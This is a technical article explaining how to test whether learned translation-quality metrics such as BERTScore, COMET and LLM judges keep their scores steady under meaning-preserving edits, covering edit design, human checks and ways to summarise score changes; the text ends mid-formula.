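# Testing Whether Learned Translation and Text Quality Metrics Ignore Changes That Keep the Meaning

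## What learned metrics do and when their scores should stay the same

Machine translation evaluation measures how good a translation is. People do this best, but human evaluation is slow and costs money, so developers of translation systems use automatic metrics, which are programs that give a translation a numerical score. Older metrics compare strings. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation of the same text, and chrF does much the same with character sequences. A learned metric uses a neural model instead of counting, either one trained on human ratings or one built on a pretrained language model. Some learned metrics also score image captions, summaries and other generated text.

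Metrics that count matching strings give a translation a lower score when the translator chooses a different but equally good word. Learned metrics are meant to do better, because a neural model can detect that two phrases mean the same thing. One can test this by changing a translation's wording, spelling or punctuation without changing its meaning, scoring it again, and measuring how much the score changes.

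### The texts a metric reads

A metric computes a score from up to three texts: the source *s*, which is the text in the original language; the hypothesis *h*, which is the translation being evaluated; and the reference *r*, which is a human translation of the same source. Reference-based metrics need *r* to compare with *h*. Quality estimation (QE) needs only *s* and *h*, so it can be used when no human translation exists.

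The usefulness of a reference depends on its quality. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's main comparison of metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) split the language pairs by how highly human raters had scored the references. The agreement of chrF, BLEU and BERTScore with human rankings of systems was about 0.15 lower on pairs with poor references than on pairs with good ones. Several reference-free language models instead agreed more with human rankings on the pairs with poor references. For 2026, the organisers replaced references written from scratch with machine output that people had post-edited or that software had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026).

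### How a metric arrives at a score

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BERTScore*, needs no human ratings at all. It splits hypothesis and reference into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs each text through a pretrained language model, which turns every token into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then computes the cosine similarity between each hypothesis token and each reference token. Every reference token keeps its best match in the hypothesis, and the average of those matches is recall. Precision runs the other way, from hypothesis to reference. With vectors scaled to length one, so that a dot product equals the cosine,

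$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{r_i \in r}\max_{h_j \in h} r_i^{\top}h_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{h_j \in h}\max_{r_i \in r} r_i^{\top}h_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Zhang and colleagues motivate the design with a paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". Soft matching is meant to reverse that order, but a synonym still loses some score, because words like "imported" and "foreign" have similar but not equal vectors. Raw scores also fall within a narrow range, so an optional rescaling subtracts *b*, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divides by 1 − *b*. This makes small score changes larger. If *b* were 0.8, a raw drop of 0.01 would become 0.05.

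The second kind of metric learns from human ratings, and what it learns depends on the form of the rating. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives the whole translation one number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, name its category and grade its severity. A minor error usually adds 1 point to the score and a major one adds 5, so lower is better. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), WMT's DA scores come mostly from non-experts and cover nearly 50 language pairs, while its MQM scores cover only a handful. WMT has since moved to error span annotation (ESA), in which raters mark the errors and then set a 0–100 score themselves. DA was still the largest source of training data for neural metrics when *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) surveyed the practice.

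COMET shows how the regression works. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, pass source, hypothesis and reference separately through a multilingual encoder, a pretrained network that maps text in many languages into one vector space. The model blends the encoder's layers with learned weights and averages over tokens, which leaves one vector per text. It then builds a longer vector,

$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,],$$

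where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The products and differences expose where the hypothesis departs from the other two texts. A small feed-forward network maps *x* to a number, and training minimises the squared gap between that number and the human rating. Nothing in this objective mentions paraphrase. Two sentences with the same meaning get the same score only if the encoder happens to place them close together or the ratings teach the network to ignore what separates them. The vector also contains *h* by itself, so the network is free to learn that certain kinds of wording tend to earn high ratings, whatever the source says.

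COMET-22, the version that most later work uses, was trained on DA ratings. BLEURT, an earlier regression metric, encodes the hypothesis together with its reference. CometKiwi does the same with the source instead of the reference, which makes it a QE metric. MetricX-25 is built on a much larger model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is trained first on DA scores and then on a mixture of DA and MQM. Juraska and colleagues also include a small share of artificial bad translations in the training data, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source and sentences with missing punctuation. The latter train the model to penalize missing punctuation. A test with altered punctuation is one way to measure how large that penalty is, which is a question of calibration.

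Prompted metrics, the third kind, replace the regression with a written prompt to a large language model, which is then called an LLM judge. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a quality score per segment (a sentence or passage that gets its own score) and do not require it to list errors. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes GEMBA V2 as prompting for error spans before a 0–100 rating. In TransRubric, which the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) presented in *Hy-MT3*, the judge checks the translation against a written rubric and records the type and severity of each issue before it gives a score. A list of errors at least lets a reader see whether the judge flagged a comma or a mistranslation.

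### Invariance and sensitivity

Write *f*(*s*, *h*, *r*) for the score. Let *h*′ be a second translation that says the same as *h* and says it equally well. A metric is invariant to the change from *h* to *h*′ if

$$f(s, h, r) \approx f(s, h', r).$$

QE metrics do not use *r*. Suppose the German source is "Die Sitzung wurde auf Freitag verschoben, weil der Direktor krank ist", and the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday because the director is ill."

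- *h*: "The meeting was postponed to Friday because the director is ill."
- *h*′: "As the director is sick, the meeting was put off until Friday."

An editor would accept either *h* or *h*′, so their scores should be nearly equal. A crude string metric, the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the reference, gives *h* a score of 0.91 (ten of eleven words) and *h*′ a score of 0.67 (eight of twelve).

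Researchers call a controlled edit a perturbation. The change from *h* to *h*′ is a meaning-preserving perturbation that also preserves quality. Many meaning-preserving perturbations lower quality, which is why the definition needs the condition "equally well". For example, removing all commas and capitalisation from *h* keeps the meaning but makes the text worse. An MQM annotator could fairly mark minor errors, and a metric would be right to take off a point or two. In such cases, the score should fall by as much as human raters would lower it, and a larger drop is overpenalisation.

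How close two scores must be to count as "≈" depends on the metric's scale and on how much its scores vary between runs. COMET-22 runs roughly from 0 to 1, while MetricX counts penalty points upwards from 0. Prompted judges can also give the same translation different scores on different runs. When the Tencent team scored each of 651 translations ten times with TransRubric, the ten scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 3.31 points out of 100. A two-point shift after an edit could therefore be due to this variation alone.

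Invariance alone does not make a metric useful, since a metric that returns 50 for every input satisfies the formula perfectly. WMT has evaluated a similar metric, Sentinel-src, which predicts quality from the source text and never receives the translation, so no edit to the translation can change its score. In the 2025 evaluation, its segment-level agreement with human raters was 0.193, against 0.558 for the best metric. A test must therefore also measure sensitivity, which is whether the score falls when meaning or quality gets worse. For example, let *h*⁻ be the meaning-altering perturbation "The meeting was not postponed to Friday because the director is ill." The word-overlap metric gives it 0.83, a drop of 0.08 for reversing the facts. The same metric drops 0.24 for a harmless rewording, so it fails because it penalizes the harmless change more.

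### Why a high correlation can hide the failure

Metrics are usually judged by how well their scores correlate with human ratings of the outputs of real translation systems. In these outputs, form and quality tend to vary together. A weak system may make more errors of meaning and also write clumsier, oddly punctuated sentences, so a metric whose scores depend on punctuation will rank it correctly for the wrong reason. A surface cue is a feature of form that changes the score without a matching change in quality.

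A metric can correlate highly with quality even when it relies heavily on a surface cue. Suppose its score is *q* + *c*, where *q* is true quality and *c* is a surface cue with the same variance, so both count equally. If *q* and *c* correlate at 0.8 in the test data, the score correlates with quality at √((1 + 0.8)/2), or about 0.95. If they are uncorrelated, that correlation is about 0.71. A perturbation test changes *c* while holding *q* fixed, so the cue's full effect appears in the score.

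Sentinel-cand, another WMT probe, receives only the hypothesis, so its scores cannot reflect whether the translation matches the source. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, its scores still agreed with human ratings slightly better than those of CometKiwi-22, which does receive the source. The agreement was 0.572 against 0.526 for ranking systems and 0.494 against 0.484 for segments. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since fluency is part of quality and is visible in the hypothesis alone. Still, a metric can evidently reach a respectable correlation with human ratings without comparing meanings.

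Standard test sets also contain few pairs of nearly identical translations. For WMT25, the organisers sent human raters only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most diversely, to avoid wasting effort on near-identical outputs. This is sensible for ranking systems, but it leaves fewer pairs in which two translations differ by a spelling or a comma.

### When a metric makes the choice

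A biased metric score misleads readers of a results table, and it also changes a system's output when the system uses that score to select translations. In QE reranking, a system produces several candidate translations and keeps the one that a QE metric scores highest. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* explains that in minimum Bayes risk decoding, a reference-based metric compares the candidates with each other, and the system keeps the one with the highest overall utility. When several candidates are equally good, any surface cue that affects the metric's score decides between them, and it does so the same way in every sentence.

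Filtering training data has a similar effect. Garland and Berger designed their metric partly for data curation, where translations that score below a threshold are discarded. If the threshold is 80 and a metric gives *h* 84 and *h*′ 78, the filter removes *h*′ and other sentences written like it. The next system learns from what is left. A metric can also be used as a reward in training, as reward models are for language models generally, and it then moves the system toward higher-scoring wording over many thousands of updates.

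Lavie and colleagues found signs of this at WMT25. They recomputed the agreement between metrics and human raters after removing translation systems that developers might have tuned on a metric. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF, which few developers now optimise for, barely changed (0.789 and 0.786). Sentinel-cand gained the most, from 0.572 to 0.684. That fits the idea that tuned systems had learned qualities of wording that metrics reward and people do not, although the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The organisers of the translation task had already cautioned, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), that ranking by automatic metrics may favour systems that use reranking.

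### Which metrics lead now

Suitably prompted large language models are now the leading metrics. The table shows how well metrics agreed with human raters in the last two WMT evaluations. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues, and *Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 figures from the official findings. "System" means ranking whole translation systems, and "segment" means scoring individual passages. The segment measures and language pairs changed between the years, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

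| Metric | Kind | 2025 system | 2025 segment | 2026 system | 2026 segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI o3) | prompted | 0.846 | 0.549 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | prompted | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | prompted | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| MetricX-25 | regression | 0.711 | 0.530 | – | – |
| COMET-22 | regression | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
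| CometKiwi-22 | regression, QE | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| BERTScore | embedding | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| chrF | string | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |

The 2025 segment results surprised the organisers. YiSi-1, which matches embeddings much as BERTScore does, came first with 0.558, followed by chrF and BERTScore, and most general-purpose language models did badly. Lavie and colleagues cite harder source texts, paragraph-length segments and a wider range of languages as possible reasons, but say they do not fully understand the outcome. A year later, the prompted models were ahead on segments as well. Newer models are the obvious explanation, but the human ratings also changed, because raters in 2026 saw three translations side by side.

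Prompting a language model does not guarantee a good metric. The 2026 entry gemba-poly, which runs on the older Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.697 across the two measures, below chrF at 0.746. Smaller models can also work well. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues got open models of under 30 billion parameters to beat traditional neural metrics at ranking systems. The Tencent team's own TransRubric reached 0.832 on the 2026 data, slightly above the 0.830 of Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model it runs on.

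All of these figures are correlations on ordinary system outputs, so they have the same blind spot as other such correlations. The older metrics are still in use. WMT listed BERTScore and COMET-22 among its planned baselines for 2026, alongside Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

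## Choosing the sentences and checking that an edit keeps the meaning

A perturbation test needs pairs of inputs that differ in one known way. Whoever builds the test has to decide which text to alter, which sentences to start from and how much to change in each. They then have to show that the altered text still means the same, which is harder.

### Which text to alter

Most tests alter the hypothesis and leave the source and reference unchanged. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. It matches how people use metrics, since competing systems differ only in their hypotheses. It also works for all useful metrics, because they all take the hypothesis as input.

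Altering the reference tests whether a translation would have received the same score if another competent translator had written the reference. *REBEAL* (2026) holds the hypothesis fixed and scores it against a clean post-edited reference and a contaminated counterpart. The violation rate is the share of segments where the contaminated reference yields the higher score, and the robustness gap is the average score with the clean reference minus the average with the contaminated one. Because the clean reference is better, a good metric has a violation rate near zero and a positive gap. If the second reference is only a rewording, the gap should instead be close to zero, and neither reference should yield the higher score much more than half the time. This test doesn't apply to QE metrics, which don't use a reference.

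Source edits test only metrics that read the source, such as COMET and the QE metrics. For example, one could misspell a German word and see whether a correct English translation scores lower. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used source edits to attack translation systems, and let each system translate the altered sentence afresh. In a metric test, the translation being scored has to stay fixed, because otherwise the score could change due to either the source edit or the new translation.

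### Which sentences to start from

The starting sentences should be good translations. Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Pushing the Right Buttons*, point out that if a translation already scores very low, damaging it may not lower the score further, so they kept only outputs that people had rated at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invariance test, an edit can also accidentally repair a bad translation. For example, one machine translation reads "There are a lot of Latin American ingredients in your Tempo and melody", where the reference has "elements". Replacing "ingredients" with the near-synonym "elements" improves the sentence, so its score should rise.

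Selecting sentences by rating can leave few to test. Of 2,000 rated sentences per language pair, Kanojia and colleagues could keep 1,245 for Russian–English but only 100 for Nepali–English. A sentence with a decent average rating can also have errors. One of their starting translations, rated 0.70, still contains the Romanian words for "far right", and so does every edited version of it.

Using one human translation as the hypothesis and another as the reference avoids the need for ratings. He and colleagues did this with 1,000 German sentences that each had two human English translations, assuming that a human translator makes fewer errors than a machine. That assumption was reasonable in 2022 but is less reasonable now, because WMT25 contained language pairs with poor references, and the subtitle of *REBEAL* begins "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation". Human translations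 may also differ in style from the machine output that trained metrics learned from. For testing current metrics, highly rated output from a strong recent system is a better starting point, provided somebody also reads it through. Sentences with two human references make a useful second sample, but those references need rating too.

If the hypotheses are made by editing the only reference, a reference-based metric compares the unedited text with itself, so any rewording can only lower the score. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) edited its references this way and could therefore test only QE metrics. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, nevertheless score altered references against the originals. They have a language model alter each reference at levels from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (severe hallucination). This can show whether a metric puts the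 levels in the right order, but the drop in score at level 0 is weak evidence of how the metric treats two equally good hypotheses.

Starting from machine output reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms in translations into French, Spanish and German. The reference contained the original word in 56% of cases and the substitute in 4.5%, so most of the edits removed a match with the reference. A tester can record whether each edit removes or adds a match, and can also include edits that replace the system's word with the reference's word.

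Another risk with old and famous texts is that the translating model has memorised a published translation. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-4o-mini's translations of texts that James Legge had put into English in the 19th century. Because the texts and Legge's translations are widely available online, the researchers first tested for memorisation and found little sign of it.

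### How many edits to make

If an altered sentence has both a new synonym and a missing comma, we can't tell which edit changed the score. Quinjica and colleagues therefore allow exactly one edit per pair. Kanojia and colleagues allow one kind of edit per sentence, which is looser because removing all punctuation, for example, may change a sentence in several places. When they choose the word to change at random, they make twenty versions of the sentence and average the scores, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice.

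Testing one, two and then three edits shows how a metric's scores change as edits accumulate. The scores should stay flat if the edits are harmless, and fall about as fast as human ratings if the edits slightly damage the text. Michel and colleagues varied the number of substitutions in this way when they collected human judgements. The share of words changed is worth reporting along with the count, because changing one word in eight is a much larger edit than changing one in forty. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), which compares defences against word-substitution attacks on text classifiers, includes a limit on that share among the constraints an attack should meet.

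### Fluent edits and rough edits

Meaning-preserving perturbations are either fluent edits, which read as well as the original, or rough edits, which make the text clumsier or less correct. The top two levels of Michel and colleagues' scale for rating pairs of sentences distinguish the two kinds of edit. A pair gets a 5 if the sentences have essentially the same meaning and are both well formed, and a 4 if they have the same meaning but some expressions are unnatural. At level 3 the sentences differ in details, and at level 2 they differ in some key information.

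An edit can be grammatical without being fluent. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of changing Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee" to "Am I gonna compare thee". This keeps the meaning but changes the register, so a translation edited this way is worse. An edit could also seem fluent to someone rating single sentences but not to someone reading the whole document. Dahan and colleagues chose synonyms that fit their own sentence but break the consistent use of a term across a document. For example, a French text that has called an event "la crise" suddenly calls it "la tourmente".

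How much a rough edit should lower the score depends on the rating scheme. Raters who give direct assessment (DA) scores for overall quality may take off a few points for bad punctuation. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) used a version of DA in which raters judged only how much of the reference's meaning the translation expressed, so a rough edit should not lower that score. The table compares both kinds of DA with MQM for the sentence "The meeting was postponed to Friday because the director is ill."

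| Edit | DA, overall quality | DA, meaning only | Added MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent: "ill" becomes "sick" | no change | no change | 0 |
| Rough: "friday" in lower case, no full stop | slightly lower | no change | about 2, for two minor errors |
| Meaning-altering: "was not postponed" | much lower | much lower | about 5, for one major error |

"No change" means no change beyond the ordinary disagreement between raters. Because MQM penalties add up, five names in lower case can lower the score as much as one reversed fact, whereas a DA rater scores an overall impression and may hardly react to the fifth name. A metric trained on MQM can therefore be right to lower its score more than a metric trained on DA. Some MQM schemes also deduct far less than a point for punctuation errors, so testers have to state which weights they assume.

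### When the check resembles the metric

When a tester swaps a word and a sentence-similarity model rates the old and new versions as nearly identical, a much lower COMET score for the new version does not prove that COMET has failed. Huang and Baldwin explain that a translation metric is itself roughly a model of semantic similarity, much like the model used to check the edit, so either one could be wrong. The metric may have penalized a harmless change, or the check may have missed a change of meaning that the metric correctly penalized, and the two scores alone can't show which.

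Agreement between the check and the metric can also mislead. If the check has the same weaknesses as the metric, it removes the edits that would have revealed them. Dahan and colleagues discard synonym edits with a low BERTScore, and BERTScore is also one of the eight metrics they evaluate. In an invariance test, such a filter would make BERTScore look better than it is, because the edits that lower its score most are the most likely to have been removed.

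The problem is more pressing now that a single prompted language model can write the edits, check that they keep the meaning, and serve as the metric under test. Eigler and colleagues consider the problem critical mainly when the judge and the generator are the same model, which was not the case in their experiments. Using different models is sensible, but two models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes.

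Huang and Baldwin also made use of the circularity by checking edits with BERTScore, the metric being tested. They looked for edited translations that BERTScore rated as close to the original but notably worse when each was compared with the reference. They required a difference below 0.3 standard deviations between the two versions and a drop of more than 0.4 standard deviations against the reference. If BERTScore were a true distance, this could not happen, because two points that lie close together cannot lie at very different distances from a third. Such a case therefore shows an inconsistency in BERTScore whatever the sentences mean. The method suits only metrics that can compare any two sentences. BLEURT treats the hypothesis and reference differently, and a search using a symmetrised version of it found no cases in 1,000 translations.

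### Edits that are safe by construction

The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to choose edits that cannot change the meaning, because they need no similarity model to check them. Quinjica and colleagues remove a space from a romanised name, or add the Chinese characters in brackets after it. Swapping two letters inside a word is a rougher edit, but it usually keeps the meaning because readers correct the misspelling as they read.

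An edit made by a rule can change the meaning even when the rule looks safe. Kanojia and colleagues class the random replacement of punctuation marks as meaning-preserving, but their own example replaces a full stop with a question mark, which turns a statement into a question. Designing edits to keep the meaning mostly fails with synonyms. They also tried a tool that uses the language model BERT to generate synonymous sentences. Given a sentence about a December hearing at which a man named Blackwood spoke, the tool produced one about a hearing in Japan and a man named Bailey. The researchers moved the whole method to their list of meaning-altering perturbations.

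Dictionaries do better than that, but they do not take context into account. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers judged word substitutions with and without the surrounding text. Substitutes from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by sense, were often related to the original word in a way that did not fit the sentence.

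### Similarity and fluency thresholds

Researchers can accept an edit when an automatic score is above a threshold. The score is usually the cosine similarity between vectors for the two words or the two sentences, and the right threshold is hard to choose. In 2020, Morris and colleagues tested edits from TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swap synonyms until a text classifier makes a mistake. They asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. TextFooler's edits, one of which changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

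Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and add a grammar checker, to bring the average up to about 4. With these stricter limits, the share of inputs on which TextFooler fooled the classifiers fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Strict limits also block some valid edits, so not all of the lost successes were false. But a study with the loose limits would have reported that the classifiers were fragile based on sentences whose meaning had changed.

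Michel and colleagues had asked a similar question about attacks on translation systems. They compared three string metrics with human ratings of 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences. chrF had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.586, against 0.440 for METEOR, which also uses stems and synonyms, and 0.415 for BLEU. On English pairs, the correlations for chrF (0.497) and METEOR (0.478) did not differ significantly. chrF is useful here because it is quite unlike a learned metric. But a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, and the comparison included no sentence encoders.

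They did not count how many attacks failed to preserve meaning, though their chrF scores give an indication. Of the French pairs that people had placed at level 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78. With three substitutions per sentence, the averages for each kind of attack, across three source languages and four translation models, were these:

- 69 to 74 when the attack could insert any word
- 73 to 78 when it had to choose among the ten nearest words in the model's vector space
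- 83 to 88 when it could only scramble letters

Attacks that could use any word often destroyed the meaning of the source, and limiting them to neighbouring words helped only partly. However, a failure rate can't be calculated from an average, and it is unclear how many bad pairs also score above 78.

Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, is a check on fluency. Huang and Baldwin allowed it to rise by at most 10. This limit catches garbled sentences but not changes of meaning, since "The meeting was not postponed" is as fluent as "The meeting was postponed."

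Combining filters also fails to remove every bad edit. Dahan and colleagues discarded synonym edits that changed more than 20% of a segment's characters, then applied their BERTScore filter. An annotator then judged 26 of the surviving French pairs, with the two versions in random order, and found both versions acceptable in only 19. In five, only the original was acceptable. Because the sample is so small, the true share of acceptable pairs could be anywhere from about 54% to 86%, and even at 86%, one pair in seven would contain an unacceptable version.

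*perturber* (2026), a service that makes such edits to questions, uses an LLM to judge whether each edit keeps the question's meaning. The LLM judged that all formatting edits and 74% of word-level edits did. Because a judge could approve any text that has barely changed, the service also reports edit distance to confirm that the wording changed. Embedding similarity proved redundant because it correlated with the judge's verdict.

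### Asking people

Human judgement avoids this circularity, and there are two ways to use it. One is to have people rate both versions, then compare the drop in their ratings with the drop in the metric's score. The edit then need not be harmless, because the ratings show how far the metric's score should fall. Huang and Baldwin did this for 2,800 pairs, with at least three ratings per pair. They randomised the order of the two versions and showed them side by side with the changed words highlighted. They expected this display to make raters exaggerate the difference, so any finding that a metric penalises an edit too heavily would be more conservative. Of every 100 items, 15 were repeats and 15 had four words removed at random, and only 66% of completed batches passed the quality check based on these items.

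The other way is to have people vote on whether each edit kept the meaning, and to drop the edits they reject. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two sentences are "similar", since people may say yes even when a one-word difference changes the meaning.

Having people approve whole kinds of edit takes less rating than having them approve each pair, but it keeps any bad pairs within an approved kind. For *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), three annotators rated 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of edit, and a kind was kept if its average reached 3 out of 5. That threshold is also low. TextFooler's average of 3.28 would have met it, although the labels on the two scales differ.

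Quinjica and colleagues had two experts in Classical Chinese vet at least 100 examples per category and kept only pairs that clearly showed the intended change and no other. This left 1,031 errors and 334 acceptable variations. The experts agreed on 67% of the examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). If specialists disagree on a third of the cases, a single annotator's approval is weak evidence. Dropping disputed pairs makes the remaining pairs trustworthy but biases the test towards easy cases.

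For fluent edits, the best standard is to have at least two people approve each pair, with automatic filters used beforehand only to reduce their work. Rough edits need ratings, because the question is how much the score should drop.

### One synonym through every check

An example from Huang and Baldwin shows how the checks differ. A system had produced "Note: I don't have an oven, just a large pot", and the attack changed "pot" to "casserole". After the change, a person without an oven has just a large oven dish or, to many American readers, a baked meal. The same swap would keep the meaning of an invented sentence such as "Bake the beans slowly in a large pot with a lid", because a casserole is a lidded dish for the oven.

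A rule that accepts any listed synonym would treat both sentences alike, and so would a similarity threshold on single words if each word has one fixed vector. The character filter of Dahan and colleagues passes both, since the edit changes about 16% of the characters in the oven-less sentence and 15% in the recipe. chrF, computed with the unedited sentence as the reference, scores the bad edit higher (86) than the good one (82), because a word at the end of a sentence is part of fewer character sequences than a word in the middle. Both scores pass the threshold of 78. The bad edit also stayed within Huang and Baldwin's perplexity limit.

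Only a check that considers the whole sentence can separate the two cases. On Michel and colleagues' scale, the recipe pair deserves a 5 and the other pair a 2 or 3, so an approval vote should keep the recipe pair and drop the other. Huang and Baldwin's raters lowered the oven-less sentence's score by 0.95 standard deviations, so the edit did damage the meaning and the check was wrong to accept it. COMET was also wrong, because it lowered the score by 2.44, more than twice as much as the raters did.

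## Turning score changes into a verdict

Once people have approved the edits, a tester scores each text before and after its edit and subtracts. Leaving the source and reference out of the notation, the change for sentence *i* is

$$d_i = f(h_i') - f(h_i),$$

so a negative *d* is a fall. MetricX counts penalties upwards, so its sign has to be flipped first. The tester then has to condense a few hundred of these differences into a judgement on the metric. There are several ways to do that, and they can disagree about which metric is best.

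### An invented example

All the sentences, ratings and learned scores in this example are invented. One reference is "The museum will close early on Sunday because of snow", and the other is "She bought a used car from her neighbour last week". Each source has a good translation and a slightly faulty one. The harmless edit changes "close" to "shut" in the museum pair and "second-hand" to "used" in the car pair. The damaging edit changes "Sunday" to "Monday" and "week" to "year".

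One metric always returns 50, another returns the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the reference, and the third is a learned metric. Each cell gives the scores of the original, the harmless edit, and the damaging edit, in that order.

| Translation | Human | Constant | Word overlap | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum will close early this Sunday because of snow. | 90, 90, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 90, 80, 80 | 84, 81, 66 |
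| The museum will close early at Sunday because of snowing. | 70, 70, 30 | 50, 50, 50 | 80, 70, 70 | 82, 82, 66 |
| She bought a second-hand car from her neighbour last week. | 90, 90, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 90, 100, 80 | 92, 90, 70 |
| She bought a second-hand car of her neighbour last week. | 70, 70, 30 | 50, 50, 50 | 80, 90, 70 | 78, 77, 62 |

### The average change and what it hides

The simplest measure is the mean score change,

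$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i .$$

For the harmless edits, the average score change is 0 for the constant metric, 0 for word overlap and −1.5 for the learned metric. Word overlap ties with the constant metric for first place, although it changed every sentence's score by ten points. "Shut" removed a match with the reference and "used" added one, so the falls and rises cancelled out.

With real metrics too, a small change in the mean can hide larger changes in opposite directions. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (Salvin and Hingmire, 2026) rewrote 1,400 Marathi translations in Latin letters and scored them again with COMET-22. The mean rose by 1.02 points out of 100, the smallest shift among the five languages tested. But the median change was −0.21. Translations in the mildest error category lost 3.72 points on average, while those in the most severe category gained 2.63.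 One translation that human raters had given 0 out of 25 gained 26.1 points. These changes made the metric worse at separating good translations from bad ones.

A measure that does not let rises and falls cancel is the share of edits that move the score by more than a threshold τ,

$$S_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\big[\,|d_i| > \tau\,\big],$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A sensible threshold is the cost of one minor error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, put scores on a common 0–100 scale, on which a minor MQM error costs 4 points. With τ = 4, the share is 0% for the constant metric, 100% for word overlap and 0% for the learned metric. The result depends on the threshold, and a change of 5 points counts the same as a change of 50. It also helps to report rises and falls separately, because a consistent fall points to a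 penalty and an even mixture points to instability.

### Why raw changes do not compare across metrics

A one-point drop means different things on different metrics. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumorn and colleagues (2022) mention researchers who distrusted BERTScore because it scored a nonsensical output at 0.74, and reply that 0.74 may be an ordinary score for bad text, given BERTScore's narrow range.

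In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared the scales of different metrics. Using 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had compared, they estimated how large the gap between two systems' average scores must be for a metric to agree with people on the better system 80% of the time. The thresholds were 2.34 points for BLEU, 1.63 for chrF, 1.24 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.56 for COMET-22, with COMET scores multiplied by 100. A one-point difference is therefore weak evidence on BLEU and fairly strong evidence on COMET-22. These thresholds apply to averages over whole test sets, not to single sentences, and the study left out metrics based on prompted language models.

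One remedy is to divide the mean change by σ, the standard deviation of the metric's scores on the unedited outputs:

$$\bar d_{\text{std}} = \bar d / \sigma .$$

In the example, σ is 5 for word overlap and 5.1 for the learned metric, so the learned metric's average change on harmless edits is −0.3 standard deviations. The constant metric has no spread, so its result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. σ also depends on the outputs being scored. If they are all uniformly good translations, σ is small and the same change looks larger. All the metrics should therefore be standardised on the same texts, as Huang and Baldwin did with 19,000 system outputs.

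Another remedy uses a catastrophic error as the yardstick. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, divide the fall for an edit by the fall for an empty translation ∅:

$$z_i = \frac{f(h_i) - f(h_i')}{f(h_i) - f(\varnothing)} .$$

A value of 0.1 means the edit lowered the score a tenth as much as deleting everything would. The paper calls this a rough estimate, since it depends on how a metric scores an empty string. Most metrics don't accept an empty string, so a lone full stop stood in for it. Ratios for shuffled or unrelated translations reached 2.20, so the empty string was not always the worst case.

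Rescaling cannot make metrics equally trustworthy. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, CometKiwi-22 agreed with people 90% of the time once two systems differed by 0.85 points, while BLEU never reached 90% agreement, however large the difference.

### Whether the metric reacts to damage

All the measures so far favour metrics that do nothing. The gap between the two kinds of edit corrects this. With the subscript *P* for meaning-preserving edits and *A* for meaning-altering ones,

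$$G = \bar d_P - \bar d_A ,$$

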